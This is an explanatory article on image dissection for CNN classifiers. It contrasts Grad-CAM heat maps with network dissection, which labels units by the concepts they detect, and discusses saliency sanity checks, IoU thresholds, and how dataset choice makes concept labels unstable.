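# Image dissection: explaining a CNN's decisions by the concepts it finds in images

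## What is image dissection, and how does it differ from justifying a prediction visually?

Image dissection explains the decisions of an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It breaks what the classifier detects in a picture into concepts, which are visual properties that people can name or recognise (snow, a wheel, a striped texture), and tries to establish which of them produced the decision. The classifiers are mostly convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN learns from labelled pictures rather than following rules that someone wrote, so an engineer can read every number inside it and still not know why it classified one photograph as a ski resort and another as a quarry.

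"Image dissection" is a loose label rather than an established technical term. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses the term *network dissection* for its method of working out what the individual parts of a network respond to. The ProtoPNet paper uses a related phrase, describing its classifier, which compares pieces of a picture with stored examples, as a network that dissects the image. In network dissection, researchers take the network apart, while ProtoPNet itself divides up the picture. The loose label covers both because each method yields recognisable pieces that may have produced the decision.

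Visual justification, the more common kind of explanation, marks the region of the picture that supports the prediction. It shows evidence compatible with the answer but not how the network computed it.

### From pixels to class scores

Our example is a photograph of a ski resort, with a white slope, a line of firs, two chalets and mountains behind. The network is VGG-16, a common CNN design. The version Bau and colleagues studied sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. It has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones.

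The network receives the photograph as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, each with three numbers for its colour. A convolutional layer applies filters to this grid. In VGG-16, a filter is a block of learned weights three cells wide and three high. The network lays the filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the number underneath, adds up the products and a learned constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative (an operation called ReLU). It then shifts the filter by one pixel and repeats this until it has covered the picture. The resulting grid of totals is an activation map. A filter together with the activations it produces is called a unit. VGG-16 has 64 units in its first layer and 512 in its last convolutional layer.

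The second layer's filters take the first layer's maps as input instead of pixels, and each later layer takes the maps of the layer before it. At several points the network also shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each block of four cells. A unit in a high layer therefore responds to a large area of the photograph, and to complex patterns built up from edges and colours. In the last convolutional layer the maps measure 14 by 14, so one cell corresponds to a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. Suppose that one of the 512 units there responds to snow. Its map for the ski photograph has high values in the cells over the slope and values near zero over the chalets. The network learned to detect snow without any label for it, since the training labels named only the scene.

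After one more shrinking, the fully connected layers take the values in all 512 maps and pass them through three rounds of weighted sums. This produces 365 class scores, or logits, one for each kind of scene. A last step converts the scores into probabilities, and the network predicts "ski resort" if that class has the highest score.

### How a heat map comes out of the same numbers

A heat map is an overlay that marks which regions of the picture mattered to a prediction; many papers say "saliency map" instead. The easiest case to understand is a CNN with a simpler ending than VGG-16's, in which the network averages each activation map down to one number and takes a single weighted sum of the averages. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, write the score of class *c* in such a network as

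$$S^c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}$$

where $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of unit *k* at position *(i, j)*, $Z$ is the number of positions, and $w_k^c$ is the learned weight of unit *k* for class *c*. Nothing in this sum fixes the order of addition. An older method, class activation mapping (CAM), adds over the units first and so obtains one number per position, $\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$. Laid over the photograph, those numbers are the heat map.

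An invented example with two units and four positions shows how the order of addition matters. A snow unit has activations of 0 and 0 in the top row and 4 and 4 in the bottom row, with a weight of 1.5 for "ski resort". A tree unit has 0 and 2 in the top row and 0 and 0 in the bottom row, with a weight of 0.5. Averaging each unit's activations, multiplying by its weight and adding the results gives a score of 3.25. Added up by position, the score splits into 0 and 0.25 for the top row and 1.5 for each cell of the bottom row, which gives a map that is bright along the bottom. Added up by unit, it splits into 3 from snow and 0.25 from trees. Each cell of the map is a total over all units, so a user who sees only the map can't tell whether the bottom row is bright because of a snow unit, a skier unit, or a unit that responds to any large pale surface. Dissection keeps the units separate, but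 real units come with only index numbers, so somebody has to find out what they respond to.

VGG-16 has no single weight running from each unit to each class, so CAM does not apply to it as it stands. Grad-CAM gets round this with gradients. The user picks a class, and the method computes how much that class's score $y^c$ would change if the activation in each cell changed slightly. Averaging those gradients over a unit's map gives the unit's weight, and the weighted maps add up to the picture:

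$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU sets cells that count against the class to zero. Software then enlarges the resulting 14 by 14 grid to the size of the photograph and colours it from blue to red. On a network with the simpler ending, the result is the same as CAM's map up to a constant factor. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 papers on maps of this family and found that most of them vary the same formula, chiefly in how they choose the weights. It also noted that the gradient version is limited because a gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in a unit, which need not equal what the unit contributed.

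For the ski photograph, Grad-CAM might return a red patch over the slope. That patch contains snow, whiteness, smoothness and the diagonal line of the hill, and the map doesn't show which of them mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues saw this problem in their own example, where the map locates the cat easily but leaves it unclear why the network predicted "tiger cat" in particular. They therefore multiplied the coarse map by the output of Guided Backpropagation, which traces gradients back to individual pixels and discards negative values on the way. The combination, Guided Grad-CAM, shows stripes, pointed ears and eyes in fine detail, but the viewer still has to identify the concept, such as "stripes".

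### Where, what and how

According to Bau and colleagues, heat maps show *where* a network looks when it makes a decision, while dissection seeks to explain "what a network is looking for, and why". For the class "ski resort", they found that the four units whose removal most reduced the network's accuracy matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. A heat map could not provide that list at any resolution. But knowing that a unit matches snow doesn't establish the "why", because the network's decision may not depend on that unit. Bau and colleagues had to switch units off to show that it did.

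*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) makes an older, different distinction. Introspection explains how a model reached its output, and justification explains how the visible evidence fits the output. For example, "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation" is introspection, while saying the bird is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes is justification. Hendricks and colleagues built a system that gives justifications because they thought these would be more useful to people without a background in computer vision.

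The training of that system shows how much a justification can differ from the computation behind a prediction. The system receives image features and a predicted species from a bird classifier that is right 84% of the time on 200 species, and it writes a sentence. The training objective rewards it for reproducing sentences that people wrote about the photographs, and for writing sentences from which a separate text classifier can guess the species. Neither part of the objective compares the sentence with what led the bird classifier to its prediction. So "red eye" can be true of the bird and typical of the species even though the classifier may have relied on the beak.

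A sentence can justify a prediction without describing how the model made it, but it misleads readers who take it for an account of the mechanism. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field, warns of a blurry line between describing things in the world and explaining how the machine classified them. The system in *Attentive Explanations* (2016) answers a question about a picture, writes a justification, and draws separate maps of the regions behind the answer and the regions behind the justification. *A Review on Explainability in Multimodal Deep Neural Nets* (2021) also distinguishes justifications from introspective explanations, which describe the model's mechanism, and concludes that real settings call for both because people find introspective output hard to follow.

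Hendricks and colleagues had sentences in mind, and heat maps fit their scheme awkwardly. Grad-CAM computes its map from the network's own activations and gradients, so the map is introspective in origin. However, it shows the viewer only a region that is consistent with the prediction, and the viewer has to supply the reason. Calling heat maps visual justifications is fair given what people can learn from them, but less so given how they are produced.

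*FICNN* (Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas, 2023) proposes a third division, between explaining a prediction and interpreting a model. *Explaining* a prediction means indicating which characteristics of one input the model took into account for one output. *Interpreting* a model means determining which features of its training data it has encoded internally and which of those are critical to how it works. This division does not match the other two. "Filter 2 has a high activation" is introspection, but it counts as explanation because it concerns a single photograph. Network dissection begins as interpretation because it catalogues units over thousands of pictures, and it applies to a particular decision only when someone connects the catalogue to a class score.

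The vocabulary has not settled since. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) treats "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms because most work in the field does. It still makes a distinction close to that between where and what, separating localization interpretability, which partitions the image into regions, from semantic interpretability, which breaks the class label down into concepts. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025) sorts the field into saliency maps, concept bottleneck models (which must pass through human-defined concepts on the way to an answer), prototype methods and hybrids. It lists the lack of a conceptual level among the weaknesses of saliency maps, since a highlighted patch does not show whether the model learned "bird beak" or just "bright area". Neither survey has a category called image dissection. Its methods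 fall mostly under semantic interpretability in the first survey, and across concept bottleneck models, prototype methods and hybrids in the second.

The border between the families is also not sharp. Wan and colleagues say that their categories mostly do not exclude one another. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas list heat maps among the ordinary outputs of interpretation methods, and Bau and colleagues display a unit by highlighting the places where its activation is in its top 1%. Eshghi and colleagues describe newer maps whose target is a text prompt, or the margin by which one class outscores a similar one. Two overlays of the ski photograph can look identical when one marks what raised the score for "ski resort" and the other marks where a snow unit fired, but only the second comes with a claim about what the marked area contains.

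### Do heat maps depend on the network?

The objection so far has been that a heat map shows a location but not the concept found there. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) raised a more basic doubt about whether the map depends on the trained network at all. In one experiment, they took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and drew heat maps for a picture of a junco, a small bird. They then replaced the learned weights with random numbers, block by block from the output down, until no learned weights remained, and redrew the maps at each step. In a second experiment, they shuffled the labels of a training set, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

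A map that reflects what the network has learned should change a great deal in both tests. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not, however far the randomisation went. Other methods gave intermediate results. With Integrated Gradients, which sums gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, the outline of the bird stayed visible after several blocks had been randomised, although the signs of the values were scrambled. The researchers found that the failing maps were strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which traces contours in any picture without using a network.

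This result most weakens the case for Guided Grad-CAM, the remedy proposed for the tiger cat. Its stripes and ears come from Guided Backpropagation, which produces much the same picture for an untrained network. The fine detail that seemed to supply the missing "what" therefore came largely from the photograph. Grad-CAM itself passed the test, but its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed, as measured by SSIM, a measure of structural similarity between two images.

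Researchers soon disputed how much the tests prove. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of pictures. If a photograph contains one centred object, an untrained network may also respond to that object, so two similar maps can both be correct. They built tasks that rule this out, such as one that places an espresso beside a baboon and lets only the espresso determine the label. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed. Guided Backpropagation marked the espresso for the trained network and both halves of the image for the untrained one. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the original style of test and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified reacts to randomised weights.

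Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that SSIM, the similarity measure used in the randomisation test, unfairly favours noisy methods. SSIM contains a term for the covariance of the maps from before and after randomisation, so a method that returns fresh random noise each time scores almost perfectly on the test because its two maps are unrelated. They also argue that randomising only the upper layers should leave parts of a map unchanged. If the intact lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so an accurate map must leave the lake dark both times. When they measured whether covering the highlighted regions lowers the network's confidence, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient methods that had beaten it in the randomisation test.

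The second argument needs some intact layers, so it cannot explain maps that stayed the same after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised every layer. Yona and Greenfeld's point about single objects explains that case better. Neither reply defends a map that does not depend on the network, and Yona and Greenfeld explicitly accept the basic idea behind the test. But the replies do undermine using the test to rank methods, and practice has moved roughly that way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, asks for the result of at least one of the randomisation tests and says that a largely insensitive method should not by itself support strong claims about a model's reasoning. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test as a complementary diagnostic and cites its shortcomings.

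Sensitivity to the weights is only a minimal requirement. People also want faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the network actually computes. The usual test is deletion, which erases the pixels that the map ranks highest and measures how fast the network's confidence falls. A lower score means a faster fall. On CNNs that inspect industrial products for defects, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) found that smooth, plausible Grad-CAM maps did no better than erasing pixels at random (Grad-CAM scored 0.486 against 0.498 for random erasure on one network, and 0.544 against 0.508 on another). Grad-CAM fared better in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026). Its maps became nearly uniform after partial randomisation, as they should, and described the network better than the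 sharper maps of a successor, Grad-CAM++, which closely followed the fingers although the network was using the whole hand.

Some of the spread comes from the tests themselves. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, notes that deletion scores are sensitive to the size of the erased patches and to what replaces them. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) argues that localization and faithfulness are different properties, so checking whether a map highlights the right object is no substitute for testing faithfulness. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), an edge-based control hit the target region in 65% of cases, more often than any heat-map method that returned a map for all 200 pictures. The study attributes this result to the dataset.

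Concept-based explanations must also be faithful to the network. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) scored Grad-CAM and CRAFT, a method that extracts concepts from a network's activations, on 90 trained states of three CNN designs. Neither method showed a consistent trend on one measure of faithfulness as the networks became more accurate. CRAFT's scores on two other measures rose with accuracy, but only in the two more complex designs.

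## How does network dissection find the concept a unit detects?

Units come with only index numbers, so researchers used to name them by showing people the image patches that activated each unit most strongly and asking for a short description. This is feasible for a layer of 256 units but slow for networks with thousands. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the naming. The method runs a network on pictures in which people have already outlined things such as cars, wheels and windows, then measures which outlines best match the areas where each unit is most active.

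### The labelled pictures

To find the concept a unit detects, researchers run a set of pictures, called a probe dataset, through the network. Bau and colleagues assembled theirs from five existing collections and named it Broden, for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. It holds 63,305 images labelled with 1,197 concepts. These include 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. The counts add up to 1,376 rather than 1,197, perhaps because some words occur in more than one category.

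Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. Software gave every pixel a colour label. A pixel can therefore have several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's left front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored distinctions such as left and right, and kept only labels with at least 10 images. The number of examples still varies widely, averaging 38 images per scene label, 491 per object label and 1,703 per material label.

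### From activations to a label

The procedure needs no retraining. The researchers run every Broden picture through the network and record the activation map $A_k(x)$ of each unit *k* for each picture *x*. They then look for the unit's threshold $T_k$, the value that its activations exceed at only 0.5% of all positions in all pictures:

$$P(a_k>T_k)=0.005$$

Every unit needs its own threshold because an activation of 10 may be common for one unit and rare for another. For a unit with a 14 by 14 map, Broden yields about 12.4 million activations, about 62,000 of which exceed the threshold. That averages about one cell per picture, but the cells are concentrated in pictures that contain whatever the unit responds to.

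The map is much coarser than the labels, so the next step enlarges it to the size of the label mask. Bilinear interpolation fills in the values between cells as weighted averages of the nearest ones. Every pixel at or above $T_k$ then becomes 1 and every other pixel becomes 0, which gives a binary mask $M_k(x)$. For each concept *c*, Broden supplies a mask $L_c(x)$ of the same kind. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area the two masks share divided by the area they cover together, with both areas added up over the pictures before the division:

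$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

In an invented set of four photographs, each 20 by 20 pixels, there are 1,600 pixels in all, so a unit's top 0.5% is 8 pixels. In a photograph of a ski slope, the unit's mask covers 6 pixels and the snow label covers 10, with 5 in common. In a photograph of a cloudy sky, the mask covers 2 pixels and there is no snow. A photograph of a snowy roof has 4 pixels of snow, none of them in the mask. The fourth photograph, of a kitchen, has no snow and no pixels in the mask. The intersections add up to 5. The unions are 6 + 10 − 5 = 11 for the slope, 2 for the sky and 4 for the roof, which add up to 17. The unit's IoU with "snow" is therefore 5/17, or about 0.29.

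Suppose that all 8 active pixels are white and that white covers 44 pixels across the four pictures. The IoU with "white" is only 8/44, or 0.18, because the unit is inactive on most of the white pixels. The unit therefore gets the label "snow", although 3 of its 8 active pixels show no snow.

Penalising breadth helps to find the concept that matches a unit most closely. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), a study of how to score such labels, imagines a unit that activates only on pets (dogs and cats). Recall, the share of a concept's pictures that activate the unit, is perfect for both "dog" and "pet". Precision, the share of activating pictures that show the concept, is perfect for both "pet" and the broader "animal", but IoU reaches 1 only for "pet".

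A unit counts as a concept detector if its highest IoU with any concept exceeds 0.04. If it exceeds this threshold for several concepts, Bau and colleagues keep only the one with the highest IoU. To compare layers, they count the different concepts that have at least one detector, which they call the number of unique detectors.

The sums in the formula include only pictures with at least one label in the same category as *c*. Without this restriction, for example, a dog unit's response to a dog in the texture collection would count as a false alarm, because that collection has no object outlines.

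### What the thresholds exclude

The two thresholds limit which concepts a unit can match, however well it detects them. Let a unit's mask cover a share *m* of all pixels and a concept a share *p*. The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller of the two areas, and the union cannot be smaller than the larger one, so

$$\mathrm{IoU}\le\frac{\min(m,p)}{\max(m,p)}$$

With *m* fixed at 0.005, this ceiling drops to 0.04 at *p* = 0.005/0.04 = 0.125 and at *p* = 0.005 × 0.04 = 0.0002. If sky covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, a unit that marks only sky cannot qualify as a sky detector. No unit can qualify as a detector for a concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels either, because the threshold always marks 0.5% of positions as active and most of those must then lie outside the concept.

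These limits are exact only if the sums run over the whole dataset. They actually run over the pictures labelled in the concept's category, so *m* and *p* are shares of the pixels in those pictures. A unit that responds mainly to textures has a larger *m* among the texture pictures, which raises the permitted range of *p* (*m*/25 to 25*m*). The restriction hardly matters for colours, since nearly all pictures have colour labels. Eleven colours divide up all the pixels, so each covers 9.1% on average, and even a perfect detector for a colour that common could score no more than 0.055. The most common colours may cover too many pixels for any unit to count as their detector.

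Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tested activation thresholds between 0.25% and 4% in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended account of the method. Looser thresholds matched more units to colours, textures and large regions. For example, a unit sensitive to paintings and another sensitive to horses were both labelled "brown" at a loose threshold. Thresholds tighter than 0.5% found fewer objects. The researchers chose 0.5% to bring out specific concepts, which is a sensible aim, but it means that "this unit detects horses" describes only the unit's strongest responses. The weaker activations, which the label doesn't describe, also feed into the next layer.

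The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient in another respect, because a mask and a concept of equal size need to share only 7.7% of their pixels to reach it. For two areas of 0.5% each, that is still about 16 times the IoU expected from random placement, so it is evidence of an association. But more than nine tenths of the unit's strongest activations can lie outside the concept the unit is named after. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, which supports the comparisons between networks more than it supports any single label.

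Many published examples score well above the minimum. Bau and colleagues show a train unit that scores 0.293 in ResNet-152, a very deep CNN, and a dog unit that scores 0.205 in VGG-16, although the best house unit in VGG-16 scores only 0.070. Even a unit with a high score can respond to things other than its labelled concept. In GoogLeNet, another CNN, a unit that scores 0.144 for "airplane" activates on white ellipsoids as well as jets, and one that scores 0.152 for "dog" also activates on horses.

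Network dissection cannot match a unit to a concept that is missing from the list, whatever the threshold. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects the corner of a room, which is not labelled in Broden. They also point out that a unit may be more specific than any concept on the list. A unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools would get a low score for "chair" and might not count as a detector.

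### Do people accept the labels?

Bau and colleagues had the labels checked by raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The units came from a version of AlexNet that classifies 205 kinds of scene. AlexNet is an early CNN with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5). Raters saw 15 pictures with a unit's most active patches highlighted and answered yes or no to whether a given word or phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from the program and others from people who had described the same units in an earlier study, and the raters did not know which phrases came from the program.

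| Layer | Units in the test | Human labels judged descriptive | Automatic labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

At conv5, the program scores within 20 percentage points of people. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result at conv1 to Broden, whose colours and textures match good descriptions of only a minority of that layer's units.

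The test left out every unit whose human description raters had rejected, which removed 62 of the 256 units at conv5. If the 71% applies to the remaining 194, about 138 units have an acceptable automatic label, or 54% of the layer. The raters also saw only each unit's strongest responses, so their approval, like the label, applies only to those responses.

Zhou and colleagues break the conv5 result down by type of concept. Raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels for object units. For scene units, they accepted 86% of the automatic labels and 81% of the human labels, though this comparison covers only 21 units. For texture units, they accepted only 39% of the automatic labels, compared with 96% of the human labels. Some of the disagreements may be about how to describe a pattern rather than where it is. For example, the program labelled one conv4 unit "chequered" where people had written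 "windows", and another "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines".

### Comparing layers, architectures and training tasks

Automatic labels let researchers compare whole networks, and Bau and colleagues mainly used the method for this in 2017. They found that colours and textures dominate the first two layers of AlexNet, and that more objects and parts appear by conv5. The human descriptions show the same trend. Of the 57 describable units at conv1, 36 have descriptions about colours, 19 about textures and 2 about objects. Of the 194 at conv5, 114 have descriptions about objects, 23 about textures and 12 about colours.

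ResNet-152 had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues later added DenseNet, which came second. Bau and colleagues concluded that deeper networks appear to allow more interpretable units. However, the networks also differ in width. The last convolutional layer has 2,048 units in ResNet-152, 512 in VGG-16 and 256 in AlexNet, and a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. VGG has the most unique detectors per unit, and Zhou and colleagues list the bias towards large networks among the weaknesses of their count.

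To test the effect of width directly, they also removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled conv5 from 256 to 768 units. The new network classified scenes about as accurately as the old one but had many more unique detectors. So width explains part of the difference between architectures, but widening conv5 further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts.

The training task also affects how many unique detectors a network has. Networks trained on Places, a large collection of scene photographs, had more than networks of the same design trained on ImageNet, where each picture is about one object. This is probably because a scene contains several objects, so detecting many kinds helps a network classify scenes. Zhou and colleagues also trained a network to write captions, and it too had many object detectors. Networks trained without human labels, for instance by solving picture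 jigsaw puzzles or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to colour in black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, which would be expected if units come to represent what the task requires.

The concept a unit detects can change during training. Object and part detectors began to appear in AlexNet after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, and one unit detected roads before it switched to airplanes. When Zhou and colleagues continued training an ImageNet network on Places, 139 of the 256 units at conv5 kept their concept. Among the others, a unit for white dogs became a unit for waterfalls. A unit's old and new concepts often shared a colour, texture or shape.

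Having more unique detectors does not make a network better at its task. Networks with more object detectors tended to provide more useful features for recognising human actions, but the best features came from ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, which has fewer object detectors than the same network trained on Places. Replacing a layer's units with random mixtures of them removes 80% of the unique detectors without reducing accuracy. Batch normalisation, a common training aid, also lowers the number of unique detectors.

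### The 2020 version

Hand-labelled outlines take a lot of work to make, and they limit the method to pictures that somebody has labelled. In 2020, Bau and colleagues replaced them with a segmentation model, a second network that marks which pixels of a picture belong to which concept, so that any picture could be used to test a unit. They studied a VGG-16 trained on Places365 and tested its units on photographs from the same collection that had been held out of training.

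They also raised the activation threshold from 0.5% to 1% of positions and scored each unit against 1,825 concepts. (The published breakdown of 335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours adds up to 1,823.) Of the parts, 1,340 are just the top, bottom, left and right halves of the box around an object, four for each object class. The list has no scenes or textures, so a unit that responds to stripes gets another label or none, and the new counts are not comparable with those of 2017. Since the segmentation model can look for every concept in every picture, the ceiling worked out above now applies directly. At a 1% threshold, a concept must cover between 0.04% and 25% of the pixels for any unit to reach 0.04.

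In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the procedure matched units with 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Many concepts matched more than one unit. This layer had the most object classes, while the number of parts peaked two layers earlier, where units matched 28 object classes, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours.

Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer matched "airplane" with an IoU of 9.0%. None of the 365 training labels is "airplane", although five are places where an airplane might be, such as "runway" and "hangar". Bau and colleagues tested the unit on ImageNet, which the network was not trained on and which has labels for airliners and warplanes. They classified a picture as an airplane if the unit's highest activation exceeded 23.4. This rule achieved a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of its accuracy on airplanes and on everything else.

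Part of the gap between IoUs of 9.0% and 85.6% may come from the fixed threshold. Suppose that airplanes filled a tenth of every picture in the five aviation classes and appeared nowhere else. They would cover about 0.14% of all pixels. Because the threshold makes a unit mark 1% of positions, its IoU could then be at most 14%, even if it marked every airplane pixel. A low IoU alone therefore doesn't show whether the unit matches the concept poorly or the concept is just rare.

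The ImageNet test is good evidence that the unit responds to airplanes outside the scenes the network was trained on, but it doesn't show that the unit responds only to airplanes. If the unit is wrong equally often on airplanes and on other pictures, about 14% of the other pictures also activate it above the threshold. Only 2 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes, so about one in 85 of the ImageNet pictures that activate the unit this strongly would show an airplane.

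The segmentation model also makes mistakes. Its mean IoU against human outlines is 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. A unit's score in this version measures agreement with the segmentation model, so the score would go up if both networks made the same mistake, such as taking clouds for snow.

### Other pictures, other labels

The most direct way to test the labels is to change the probe dataset and see whether they stay the same. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the 2017 procedure twice on a small ResNet that classifies Places365 scenes, using a different collection from Broden each time, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). In one layer, 123 units qualified as concept detectors both times. About half of them received very different labels in the two runs, 60 according to the main text and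 69 according to the appendix.

A few units from their results give an idea of the range:

| Unit | Label from ADE20k (IoU) | Label from Pascal (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 463 | snow (0.059) | snow (0.118) |
| 454 | car (0.218) | car (0.156) |
| 435 | runway (0.072) | airplane (0.189) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | tv monitor (0.086) |

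Ramaswamy and colleagues count runway and airplane as similar, which is generous, so the disagreement could be put higher still.

These units may be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, and each dataset may reveal a different one. Ramaswamy and colleagues rejected this explanation because only 7 of the 69 units exceed 0.04 for both of their labels. But this check can miss polysemantic units, because a unit can't exceed 0.04 for a concept that covers too few pixels in the dataset. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. If they filled 4% of each ADE20k image they appear in, they would cover 0.02% of that dataset's pixels, and no unit could qualify as a dog detector there.

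The procedure contributes to the problem because it marks the top 0.5% of positions in any set of pictures. If the concept a unit responds to most is scarce, the threshold drops until something else fills the mask. The same concept can also look different in the two collections. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

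Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe pictures that resemble the network's training pictures. To measure the resemblance, they reset the network's last layer and retrained it on each probe dataset to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of those predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, so ADE20k is closer to the training set, Places365. Yet Pascal often gives the higher IoU, as with the bus label for unit 257. A high IoU on one probe dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that the label holds for the pictures the network was built for. The 2020 version of network dissection uses probe pictures like those recommended, but its concept list still depends on what the segmentation model can recognise. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their finding rests on a single scene classifier.

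Explanations that combine several concepts also depended on the dataset. For the class "hockey arena", the weighted list of concepts from ADE20k contained grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, whereas the list from Pascal contained plaything and road. A concept can also be represented by a direction, which is a weighted combination of units. For 32 concepts, the directions computed from the two datasets for the same concept were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1 (1 would mean the same direction).

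They had two further doubts about Broden's concepts. The first was that many were harder for a network to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. On a scale adjusted for how common each label is, simple classifiers reached a median precision of 7.6% for Broden concepts, against 37.5% for the Places365 classes. "Toilet" and "bathtub", for example, were both harder than "bathroom". If bathtubs are harder for a network to recognise than bathrooms, it may not recognise bathrooms by their bathtubs. Some of the difference may come from the amount of training data, since Places365 has over 4,000 training pictures per class while the average Broden object has 491.

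The other doubt was about the length of the concept list. The researchers asked 100 people to find concepts in pictures and use them to guess the network's answer. Participants spotted 71.7% of the concepts present when they had 8 to look for, and 56.8% when they had 32. When asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. A vocabulary of 1,197 concepts may suit a program that labels units, but an explanation written for people has to leave most of them out.

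### Error bars for a label

More recent work tries to attach a measure of uncertainty to the labels. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the probe dataset as a random sample and ask how far the measured score can be from the true one. They simplify each picture to two yes-or-no facts, whether the unit is active and whether the concept is present. For one concept, the error in the IoU is then at most

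$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, where *n* is the number of pictures in which the unit is active, the concept is present, or both. Choosing the best of many concepts gives chance more opportunities to mislead, so for a list of |C| concepts δ becomes δ/|C|. The true score of the chosen concept is then within 2*r* of the best one available.

With Broden's 1,197 concepts, 95% confidence and 1,000 such pictures, *r* is 0.073, almost twice the 0.04 cut-off. Reducing *r* to 0.01 would take about 54,000 pictures. This is a worst-case bound and typical errors should be smaller, but a best score of 0.05 computed from a few hundred pictures is weak evidence for naming a unit after that concept.

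In one of their simulations, the concept is rare, appearing in 0.1% of pictures. The unit is active in 5% of pictures, including nine out of ten of those with the concept. Its true IoU is 0.018, so it would fail the usual cut-off even though it detects most pictures with the concept. Accuracy, the share of pictures in which the concept and the activation are both present or both absent, needed the fewest pictures to estimate reliably. But this unit's accuracy would be about 95%, even though 98% of the pictures that activate it don't contain the concept.

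Yan and colleagues propose reporting a set of candidate concepts for a unit instead of a single name. They draw many random resamples of the probe dataset, repeat the labelling on each, and build a set with a guaranteed probability of including the right concept. This better reflects the uncertainty about a unit such as number 257, whose ADE20k label of "tent" barely passed at 0.042.

The same sensitivity affects circuits, the subnetworks that researchers identify as encoding a concept. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the circuits found by existing methods depend strongly on the chosen pictures and often fail to transfer to different ones. Its method keeps only components that provably remain in the circuit after a limited number of edits to the dataset. For "African crocodile", it kept a unit for teeth and dropped a spurious one for birds.

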